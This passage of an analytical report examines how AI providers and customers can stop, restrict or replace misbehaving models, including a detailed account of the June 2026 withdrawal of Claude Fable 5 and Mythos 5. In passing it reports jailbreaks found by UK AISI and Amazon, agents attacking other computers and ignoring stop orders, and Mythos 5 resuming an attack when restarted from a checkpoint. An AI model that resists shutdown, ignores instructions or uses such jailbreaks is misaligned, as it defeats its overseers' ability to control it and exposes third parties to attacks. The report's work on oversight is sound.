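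Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of these classified entries included a restriction or withdrawal. As a share of all 9,705 entries, the range is 14% to 18%. Perez also found stops in about a fifth of incidents, although the two studies define a stop differently. Lawsuits, investigations and other legal action were more common, appearing in 33.5% to 44.6% of classified entries.

These figures are imprecise. When two people independently labelled 300 of the entries, one found restrictions on a system or its features in 39 and the other in 56. GPT-5-mini found them in 50. It was given the names of the 32 types but not their definitions, and one of the other types, "Incident Response & Recovery", can also include shutdowns and rollbacks. GPT-5-mini recorded no restriction for a case in which the owner of the news site CNET paused AI-written articles after errors came to light. It did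 record one for a case in which ChatGPT falsely called a Norwegian man a murderer, but the restriction in that article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated tool.

News coverage causes a larger distortion, because outlets report lawsuits and public apologies but seldom quiet fixes. This study, like Perez's, therefore probably misses many rollbacks. It also counts an announcement as a response whether or not the company followed through, so X's January statement would count as a restriction even where the "edit image" button still worked.

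### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

Stopping an agent partway through a task may do more harm than stopping a chatbot partway through an answer, which leaves an unfinished sentence. Suppose the bank has 200 agents moving customers' standing orders, such as monthly rent payments, to a new system. For each customer, an agent deletes the old order and then creates a new one. This takes a minute, and for three seconds of that minute the customer has no standing order.

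The bank discovers that the agents enter the wrong amount for one customer in 100. If it stops them all instantly, about ten customers will be in the three-second gap and their rent won't be paid. If it lets the agents finish the whole job, they will run for five more hours, process 60,000 more customers and get 600 amounts wrong. The best choice is to let each agent finish the customer it is working on and then stop, which takes at most a minute and leads to about two more errors.

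This works only for a clumsy agent. An agent that is attacking other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, can do a lot of damage in a minute and may not stop when told. The bank should cut off such an agent at once and repair the half-finished work later.

Better design makes an instant stop less harmful. The bank's software can treat the deletion and the new order as a single transaction, so either both happen or neither does. It can also hold outgoing payments for ten minutes, which gives staff time to cancel them.

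A provider has a harder choice than the bank, because it can't see what its customers' agents are doing. If it shuts down a model instantly, thousands of agents stop at arbitrary points in their tasks. It could instead refuse new tasks and serve existing ones for another ten minutes, but it may not be able to tell a new task from the next step of an old one. Customers could help by marking which requests start new tasks.

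Restricting a model is a middle option between leaving it running unchanged and shutting it down. O'Brien and colleagues' list includes limits on autonomy, such as preventing a model from setting itself new goals or letting it answer questions but not carry out tasks. The bank's agents could keep proposing changes to standing orders, but an employee would have to approve each one. That would be slow with 60,000 customers left, but the most urgent cases would still be handled.

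To stop an agent that ignores instructions, the bank can revoke its credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. This doesn't always work immediately, because some systems accept a revoked key until it expires, perhaps an hour later. The agent may also have created extra accounts that nobody knows about. Without credentials, the agent can't clean up what it has done, so staff need their own access to do it.

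They also need a record of every action the agent took. They can work backwards through it to reverse some actions, such as by recreating a deleted order, restoring an old address or cancelling a booking. They can't unsend an email, and getting a payment back may depend on the recipient. Even reversible steps need care, because if a customer has raised her rent payment since the agent changed it, an automatic undo would restore the wrong amount.

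Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct requires the company's own models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. In October, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

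Nadella's requirement is safer to rely on, provided that the mechanism for stopping the model is outside it. Training a model to accept shutdown is worthwhile, but that training may not have worked on a model that misbehaves. For the bank, an authorised person means someone on duty who can stop the agents, cut off their credentials and find out which customers they were working on.

Many agent programs save checkpoints, records of the task so far, so they can continue after an interruption. The bank could use one to hand the remaining standing orders to another model. But a checkpoint may preserve the misbehaviour. In the UK test, Mythos 5 resumed the attack when researchers restarted it from a summary of its earlier work. Before continuing from a checkpoint, someone should remove the old agent's plans and keep only the facts the bank can check: which standing orders exist, which are missing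 and what amount each customer chose.

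## Keeping a reduced service running

The bank can hand its remaining standing orders to another model only if it has already tested that model on the task. Any other fallback, such as simpler software or a team of people, needs similar preparation. Engineers call it graceful degradation when a service gradually loses quality or features instead of failing completely. Designing a service this way also makes halting the model less disruptive.

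### From the full model to a clear refusal

For safety-critical customers, O'Brien and colleagues suggest falling back to an earlier model, to software without AI or to human operators. A provider could also keep the same model running without its tools or, as a last resort, clearly refuse requests.

Suppose a health insurer receives 6,000 claims every working day. A model reads the hospital letters and invoices, uses a tool to look up the customer's policy, and drafts a decision. Fifty employees check the drafts, each working seven hours a day. Checking a draft takes three minutes, while handling a claim without the model takes 15.

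| Service | What the insurer needs in advance | What it loses | Claims settled per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Staff to check the drafts | Nothing | 6,000 |
| Same model without tools | Prompts tested without the tool; staff access to policy records | Automatic look-ups, which cost staff two more minutes per claim | 4,200 |
| Earlier or smaller model | Prompts tested on past claims; spare capacity on that model | Some accuracy; staff handle the 10% of claims it can't read | 5,000 |
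| Fixed software rules, plus staff | Up-to-date rules; forms with separate fields for treatment and price | Judgement; the rules settle 40% of claims and staff work through the rest | 3,800 |
| People alone | Trained staff; searchable records; an order of priority | Most of the speed | 1,400 |
| Clear refusal | A message with a phone number and the time of the next update | The whole service | 0 |

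The insurer shouldn't necessarily go down the ladder in order. If the look-up tool returns the wrong policies, the insurer should remove the tool and keep the model. If the model misreads prices, removing the tool doesn't help. The earlier model is a better choice, and it also settles more claims. The software rules can't read a hospital letter, so they work only if customers have entered the treatment and the price in a form. An insurer that dropped its forms when it adopted the model has lost this option, perhaps without noticing.

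Say 300 of the daily claims are urgent because a hospital is waiting for approval before it treats someone. Fifty people can handle these on the same day without a model, but only if they can tell which claims are urgent. If the model used to do the sorting, the claim form needs a box that the hospital can tick to mark a claim as urgent.

The backlog may outlast the halt by weeks. After five days with only people processing claims, 23,000 claims are waiting. Once the full model returns, staff can check 7,000 drafts a day, only 1,000 more than the number of new claims, so clearing the backlog takes 23 working days. With the software rules also running, it takes 11 days.

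It is better for the website to refuse claims clearly than to accept claims nobody will read, because a patient who knows that the insurer can't decide today can phone about an urgent operation.

### Waymo's pause on freeways

A company doesn't have to reduce its whole service if a fault affects only part of it. On 11 November 2026, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, describes another car trying to pass a Highway Patrol vehicle that was slowing traffic.

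The order covered only California, despite the Technopolis headline. Waymo chose to pause freeway rides in its other markets too. Its cars kept serving city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week, Fortune reported in November. Passengers could still get to most places, though some trips would take longer.

This restriction was workable because Waymo can draw the boundary on a map and a car can detect whether it is inside. It may not remove the fault, since cities have construction sites too. The main benefit may be that cars drive more slowly there and have more time to stop. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second such halt in the state in 2026. Waymo had taken corrective steps after similar incidents in May, but they evidently weren't enough. The DMV will lift the new restriction only when Waymo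 shows that its correction works.

### Claude Fable 5's automatic fallback

A provider can keep a language model running but keep it away from certain subjects. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect requests on risky subjects. When a classifier flags a request, one of Anthropic's less capable Opus models can answer instead. Anthropic built this to prevent misuse, but a provider could do the same with a model that misbehaves on one subject, if software can recognise that subject.

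The arrangements have changed since Anthropic announced the model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current arrangements, which also apply to Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

| Subject of the request | At launch | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers most requests | Opus 5 answers many requests that could serve either research or weapons |
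| Building advanced AI models | Fable 5 gives a weakened answer without telling the user | Opus 5 answers a narrow set of requests |
| Copying Fable's abilities to train a rival | Opus 4.8 answers | Nobody answers requests that try to extract Fable's reasoning |

In Claude's apps, a notice explains the switch and a label names the model that answered. Opus then stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes back. Users can turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads. If an employee of the insurer uploads a claim with a toxicology report, the report could trigger a switch even if the employee's message doesn't mention poisons.

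API customers get no automatic fallback unless they set one up. Without one, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a flagged request returns a refusal with the success code 200 and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If the classifier is triggered before the model has written anything, the answer is empty. The insurer's software could therefore file a blank decision as a success if it checks only the code. With fallback switched on, the response includes the name of the model that answered, but the insurer has to pass that on to the employee who checks the draft.

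This fallback also doesn't protect customers against outages. It starts only when a classifier declines a request, so if Fable is overloaded or its server fails, the customer gets the error. A customer that wants to keep working after a withdrawal would need to build its own way to switch to another model.

Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports higher rates from independent testers. The testing company Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, and the rate was about 35% on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. The tests contain more science questions than most people's conversations do, so these figures are compatible with Anthropic's. They also show that an average over all users can be a poor guide for a customer with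 specialised work.

Anthropic made the launch filter broad on purpose. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August the company retrained the biology classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The cybersecurity filter had meanwhile become stricter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that a new classifier, added before the model returned from its June suspension, flags harmless coding requests more often.

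### The dispute over silent downgrades

Anthropic at first did not tell users when it applied one of these safeguards, which covered requests to help build advanced AI models. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, Fable 5 would answer these requests itself rather than pass them to Opus, but less effectively, because Anthropic would have altered the prompt or adjusted the model's internal workings (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

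Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the critics included safety experts who usually side with the company. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself because Anthropic would still use its best model for the research it was hindering for others.

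On 10 June, one day after the release, Anthropic agreed to make the hidden safeguard visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one could be narrower and ready sooner, with few false alarms. The company apologised and called this "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction, defending it partly on national security grounds, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the switch to a visible fallback on 11 June.

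Anthropic's concern about probing was reasonable, because someone who sees every refusal can reword a request until it gets through. But 0.03% is about one request in 3,300, and customers who can't tell which one have reason to doubt all the others. Secrecy also makes false alarms hard to count, because a user who gets a poor answer to a harmless question doesn't know there is anything to report. Anthropic has since found another way to discourage probing, which is to charge for some refusals, including those about building AI models, even when the customer receives no output.

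The case for telling users about a downgrade is even stronger when the cause is a misbehaving model. The insurer's employees can check drafts more carefully if they know that an older model wrote them. There is no attacker to hide the downgrade from, and hiding it would itself degrade the service without users' knowledge.

### Whether a weaker answer counts as uptime

Under the cloud companies' definitions, a weaker model's answer counts as uptime, and so does a refusal returned with code 200, though the two can be very different for customers. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the refused questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 93.18% to 55.56%. Fallback therefore made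 a large difference for customers with scientific work but hardly mattered to the average customer.

Suppose a provider halts a model for three days in a 30-day month and an older model answers every request during that time. If those days count fully as uptime, the month's uptime is 100%, but the provider could also serve a cheaper model all month without breaching the SLA. If they count as downtime, uptime is 90%, and the provider owes the same credit as if it had offered no substitute.

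Reporting reduced service separately and giving partial credit for it would be fairer. The insurer settles 5,000 of its 6,000 daily claims with the earlier model, so it could count each of those days as five-sixths of a day. Uptime for the month would then be 98.3%. Because the weight would differ for every customer, this is practical only in negotiated contracts. A public status page could still show how long full service, reduced service and complete outages each lasted.

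### Keeping access for critical customers

A provider can also keep the full model running for a list of critical customers and halt it for the rest, as in O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios. It can draw up the list when it releases the model or later. Anthropic did something similar in June 2026, when it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations after the government approved this on 26 June. Fable 5 returned for everyone else days later.

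Listing the customers to exempt from a shutdown is hard because the provider may not know who they are. A hospital may reach the model through a company that sells medical records software, and the provider may know only the software company. It must then either cut off the hospital or exempt the software company, and with it every dentist and gym that uses the same product.

Attackers might break into an approved account, or a customer's own employee might misuse one. The provider can limit the damage by approving a particular use instead of a whole account. A hospital that normally sends 2,000 discharge letters a day has no need to send 50,000 requests about computer networks, and simple software can block them. This restriction is least useful for cybersecurity firms, whose legitimate requests look much like an attacker's.

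Selective access suits misuse much better than misbehaviour. If criminals are exploiting a model, letting a hospital keep using it does little harm. But if the model gets drug doses wrong, exempting the hospital from a shutdown leaves the model running where its mistakes could kill someone. The hospital then needs a different fallback, and should be among the first to get one.

### How fallbacks fail

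An older model may have the same fault as the one it replaces. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share the same underlying model, it judged that they showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to Opus 4.8's. That is reassuring about the new model, but less so about using Opus 4.8 as a fallback, because models from one company can share training data and methods. A competitor's model may also have the same fault. Anthropic tested eight other models, including two from OpenAI and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, on the exploit demonstration that had contributed to the June order, and all eight could produce it. Before switching, a provider or customer should put the substitute through the same test that exposed the fault.

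The substitute may also respond differently to the same prompt. For example, the insurer's prompt might tell the model to leave the treatment date blank if the letter doesn't give one, but the substitute might write "not stated", which the insurer's software rejects. Even switching between Anthropic's own models can lose information. Opus 4.8 can't read the reasoning that Fable 5.1 recorded earlier in a conversation, so Anthropic's API drops it. Shelby recommends putting a layer of software between a company's applications and the model so that the company can change providers. This makes it easier to connect another model, but someone still has to test the prompts with it.

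Agents' Last Exam gives one measure of how switching models affects results. Fable 5 working alone succeeded on 22.8% of tasks, compared with 17.6% where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Opus 4.8 alone succeeded on 15.8%. The classifiers selected tasks on particular subjects, not at random, so the drop of about five points isn't due only to switching. Switching to another company's model could well lower the success rate by more.

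Customers may all choose the same substitute. Suppose company A handles 40% of all requests, and companies B and C handle 30% each and have enough chips for 40% each. If A halts its models and its customers split evenly, B and C each receive 50% and must turn away one request in five. If A's customers all move to B, it must turn away three in seven, including some from customers who never used A. Anthropic warns of a smaller version of this problem on its API, where an overloaded fallback model leaves the customer with the original refusal. The insurer can reserve capacity on the substitute, but it must pay for it even in months when it doesn't use it. It also can't see how many other firms have the same plan, which Shelby considers a reason for regulators to look at the whole sector.

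Companies take staff for granted more often than any other fallback. Shelby calls a plan to use staff "fictional" unless the company still employs enough of them, they still know how to do the work and they practise it. In one of Shelby's examples, a firm introduces an AI assistant and keeps a contact centre as a backup. Each quiet month makes the contact centre look like a waste of money, so the firm is tempted to shrink it until it can no longer take over. Shelby gives no data on how often this happens, but the incentive is plausible.

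The insurer's 50 employees can settle 1,400 claims a day by hand at 15 minutes each. After two years of only checking drafts, they might need 25 minutes per claim and settle only 840 a day. If the insurer has also cut the team to 15, they can settle 252, fewer than the 300 urgent claims that arrive each day. Handling a dozen claims a month without the model would take each employee three hours, or about 2% of their working time.

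## The sudden withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew both from all customers on the night of Friday 12 June. Fable 5 was on general sale, while Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was available only to a small group of partners. The withdrawal is unusually well documented because several companies posted dated notices and a programmer recorded when his access ended.

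### From release to shutdown

On the day Fable 5 was released, Xander Davies of UK AISI wrote that his team had needed only a few hours to find a jailbreak that drew harmful answers to single questions. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes got the model through several steps of an attack. Wheatley (2026) quotes Davies in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* and also reports that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information that could help in cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the finding.

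According to David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, the White House then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to patch Fable 5 or take it down, and he declined. The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on the afternoon of Friday 12 June.

There are good records of the hours that followed. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's status notice, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces Amazon's. Willison's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) includes the log of a script that sent "hi" to the model about once a minute.

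| Eastern time, 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces that it has suspended both models |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison can still use Fable 5 on the Claude website and in Claude Code |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| Just before 9:58 p.m. | Fable 5 answers Willison's script for the last time |
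| 9:59 p.m. | The API returns an error |

According to Willison's log, Anthropic took four hours and 38 minutes to comply, though other customers may have lost access earlier or later. The status notice, posted at 1:50 a.m. London time, described the suspension as complete while the API was still responding, so a customer who saw it then had about an hour to prepare.

The error was a 404, which AWS and Google leave out of their uptime calculations. The error message included an instruction to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's server did not forward requests to that model. Customers' software kept failing until someone changed the model's name, unless it had its own fallback. Many programs wait and retry after an error, which helps when a server is overloaded but not when the model is gone. An agent halfway through a task would have failed at its next step. Anthropic's statement that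 evening offered no extra time to finish work in progress.

### How the halt reached resellers

Amazon runs the copies of Claude on Bedrock, so it had to cut off access itself. It did so at Anthropic's request, for all users in all regions, because of the jailbreak Amazon's researchers had found. It told customers in a notice that every other model, including Opus 4.8, still worked.

GitHub (2026) announced Fable 5 for Copilot, its programming assistant, on the day the model was released. On 12 June it added a note at the top of the announcement to apologise and say it had suspended the model throughout Copilot. Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 remained available. Anthropic's later plan to restore access on Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry confirms that customers there had lost it too.

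Smaller resellers were slower to tell their customers. Netlify, a web-hosting company, has a gateway that forwards requests to AI models. At 4:25 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, more than six hours after Willison's script failed, it posted a notice that Fable 5 requests were failing. According to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), Netlify marked the incident as resolved on Monday, although Fable 5 remained suspended for more than two weeks after that.

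Status pages gave little sense of how serious the suspension was. IsDown's copy of Anthropic's notice lists it as a "minor" outage, but Pingoru's *Is Anthropic down?* (2026) records it as lasting 19 days, longer than any other incident in the previous 12 months.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, and the order took effect at once. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including the company's own employees.

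Blocking foreign internet addresses, which Anthropic could have done within minutes, would not have been enough. Steptoe, a law firm, explains that under the rule on "deemed exports", giving a foreign national access inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Giving access to a Canadian engineer in Seattle who was not a permanent resident would therefore have counted as an export to Canada. Because the rules exempt lawful permanent residents, Anthropic would have needed to know people's immigration status as well as their citizenship. For business customers, it often knew only which company held the account.

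The return of Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June suggests that a selective halt might have been possible with more time. Anthropic could perhaps have kept Fable 5 running for selected American companies too, if those companies had vouched for their staff and the government had agreed. It couldn't have organised that on a Friday evening, and a mistake would have meant breaking export law. An order that allowed a few days to comply would probably have cut off fewer people, but it would also have given anyone exploiting the jailbreak a few more days to use it.

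### The dispute over the jailbreak

Sacks said the jailbreak was serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's case that a trusted partner had demonstrated the problem, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort.

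Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the flaws Fable 5 found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts.

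Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on the Amazon finding. All eight of the other models Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement did not mention that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic disclosed this on 30 June.

The UK result is stronger evidence for the government's general concern because it involved harmful answers and steps of an attack, not just bug-finding. But nobody has established that it influenced the order. Officials may have had good reason to worry about Fable 5's safeguards but based the order on a weak example.

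The government also treated Anthropic differently from its competitors. According to Rozenshtein, it reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order as proof that the blacklisting had been right. Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, who blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering". The same article points out that the order cut off allied governments from a model that mattered to their security.

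### Was access to the model an export?

Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in the letter. It relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in specific countries, such as Russia and China, yet it covered every foreign national. It also treated use of the model as a "release" of the technology, even though people who use Fable 5 over the internet see only its answers, not its weights or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally not counted cloud computing as an export.

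The government could respond that a model's answers can reveal the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model millions of questions and train its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained about Chinese companies doing this. But the department's rules don't treat ordinary software as released just because an expert could reconstruct the source code from it, so the government would need to explain why AI models are different. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover it. He still considers the legal basis plausible.

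The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects to the choice of export controls as the tool. Export controls normally restrict particular uses, such as developing a weapon, but here they took an entire service away from a whole class of people.

These doubts did not help customers on 12 June. A provider that receives such a letter has to comply before a court decides whether the letter was lawful, and that decision may take months.

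### What customers lost

Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company and Anthropic customer, sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order. It alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion said Fable 5 was integral to building and operating its platform and claimed a contractual right to use it, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports. It also alleged that every further day of the shutdown disrupted its product and operations, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S.*

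These are allegations by Legion, which needed to show serious harm to get an injunction. Fable 5 had been on sale for just over three days, and it would be surprising if a business had come to depend on it for survival so quickly. Legion may have planned a product around Fable 5 that Opus 4.8 couldn't support, which would be a real loss but a different one from losing a model its survival already depended on. Legion's claimed right to the model also looks doubtful if it bought on Anthropic's standard terms, which don't promise that any particular model will stay available.

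Other accounts are anecdotes. A reviewer at ServeTheHome, a computer hardware site, lost a programming workflow in which Fable 5 had been making solid progress, and found Opus 4.7 and 4.8 much less accurate at the same work (*Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). This is believable, since customers had presumably chosen Fable 5 for tasks that older models did badly, but one workflow is little evidence of how many customers had the same problem. The notices from GitHub and Netlify show that requests failed, but not how much work was lost.

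Nobody could tell customers how long the suspension would last. In mid-June, prediction markets put the chance that the models would be back in the United States by 1 July at between 58% and 67%. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), a technology site, reported that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June with nationality checks, then corrected the report because both models were still offline on 22 June. Customers had little information to help them decide whether to rewrite their prompts for Opus 4.8 or wait.

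Customers who switched to another Claude model were still exposed to Anthropic's ordinary service faults. On 23 June several Claude models returned more errors than usual, affecting the API, the website and Claude Code (The Next Web's *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026)). A customer whose only fallback was another Claude model could have lost access to both within the same fortnight.

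Anthropic apologised, but neither its statement of 12 June nor its post of 30 June offered refunds or service credits. When Fable 5 came back, subscribers on several plans could use it for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they would have to pay extra. Anthropic extended the offer to 12 July after complaints, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026). The offer may have reduced subscribers' annoyance, but Anthropic didn't present it as compensation.

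There is more advice for customers than evidence of how they changed their arrangements afterwards. ServeTheHome recommends running some models on one's own machines and putting a router in front of important agents, much like Shelby's software layer for changing providers. Its reviewer notes that a router doesn't help if only one model can do the task accurately or if the government halts several at once. Knowing whether the June withdrawal changed customers' habits would require figures on how many bought service from a second supplier or tested one.

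### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic returned Fable 5 to sale without retraining it, by adding a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the center's researchers considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the old safeguards were hardly a reason to withdraw the model.

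The repair was a restriction, so a restriction might also have been enough on 12 June. Anthropic could have temporarily sent every request about software vulnerabilities to Opus 4.8 while it trained a better classifier. Programmers would have noticed, because finding a vulnerability is hard to distinguish from fixing a bug, but novelists and accountants could have kept using Fable 5. The order did not allow this, because it covered all use by foreign nationals, whatever the subject.

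Anthropic also agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", to work with the government on protocols for future releases, and to report malicious activity, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which 9to5Mac quotes. In its own post, Anthropic offered officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and computing power for joint research. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services the next day and on the major cloud platforms soon after, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

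Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

Such a scale would have been useful in June, but might not have settled the argument. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same, and apparently low on the second. It might score high on the other two, since asking a model to fix flaws in code takes little skill and is an obvious thing to try. Anthropic's proposal didn't include a way to combine the four scores. An official who cared most about the last two could still have wanted Fable 5 taken offline, while Anthropic, looking at the first two,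 wanted it kept online.

### Licensing in practice

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing advanced models before release. Developers could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days, and the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, according to another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026). After 12 June, developers had reason to doubt how voluntary the reviews were. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers approved by the government, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

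In August the White House went through a fuller framework with selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during a review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access to it and log who used it. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, and companies it hadn't invited didn't know what was in it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the June controls had turned the system into de facto licensing, "voluntary" in name only.

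Conner (2026) made a similar argument in *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare in October. Because the framework was still secret, outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who could see it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

"De facto licensing" seems a fair description. Developers don't formally need a licence, but one that releases a powerful model without the government's agreement now knows it could have to withdraw the model three days later. There is still little evidence of how the system works, mainly one withdrawal and one limited release.

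For customers, a review before release is much less disruptive than a withdrawal afterwards. The limits on GPT-5.6 Sol delayed access to a new model without interrupting anyone's existing service. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls what happened to Anthropic the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after deployment. The Atlantic Council wants the Commerce Department to publish its criteria for restricting a deployed model and Congress to put them into law. A bank could then estimate its risk of losing a model, which it can't do while the framework is secret.

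### A halt that Anthropic did not choose

Anthropic took less than five hours to remove Fable 5, a model it describes as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It is therefore technically possible for a provider to withdraw even a very widely used model on the day it decides to. The withdrawal was tolerable because Opus 4.8 was still running. Many customers had been using Opus 4.8 until that Tuesday, so their prompts and tests for it were only a few days old. If they had been using Fable 5 for a year, many would have rebuilt their software around it and thrown the old prompts away.

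It was also safe to move users to the older model, Opus 4.8, because the concern was misuse and Opus 4.8 was less capable of helping attackers. If Fable 5 had been lying to users about blocked cards, Anthropic would have had to check that Opus 4.8 didn't do the same before moving users to it.

Anthropic also didn't have to weigh uncertain evidence against the downsides of stopping, because the letter left it no choice. If Sacks's account is right, the company did have a choice earlier that week and declined to withdraw the model. But it believed the flaw was minor, so we can't infer how it would respond to one it considered serious.

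The order also protected Anthropic from some of the consequences. Anthropic's contracts clearly allow suspension when the law forbids it to serve a customer, and customers could blame the US government, as Legion did when it sued the United States. If Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 on its own because the model was misbehaving, Legion could have sued only Anthropic.

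## How dependence raises the cost of stopping

Customers had only three days to become dependent on Fable 5. Over a longer period, dependence on a model can build up in at least seven ways, and the people who benefit from that dependence don't always bear the losses when someone stops the model.

| Form of dependence | Why a halt costs more | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Software written around one model | Engineers must rework prompts, tests and connections before another model can take over | The customer |
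| Lost skill | Staff work more slowly or make more mistakes without the model | The customer; end users |
| Removed staff | Nobody is left to do the work by hand | The customer; end users |
| Many firms using the same few providers | Services fail together and substitutes run out of capacity | End users; firms that never used the model |
| Personal attachment | Users lose a companion as well as a tool | End users; the provider, if they protest or cancel |
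| The provider's sales | Revenue stops, and some customers may not return | The provider |
| The provider's internal use | Engineers lose a tool they may need for the repair | The provider; everyone waiting for the repair |

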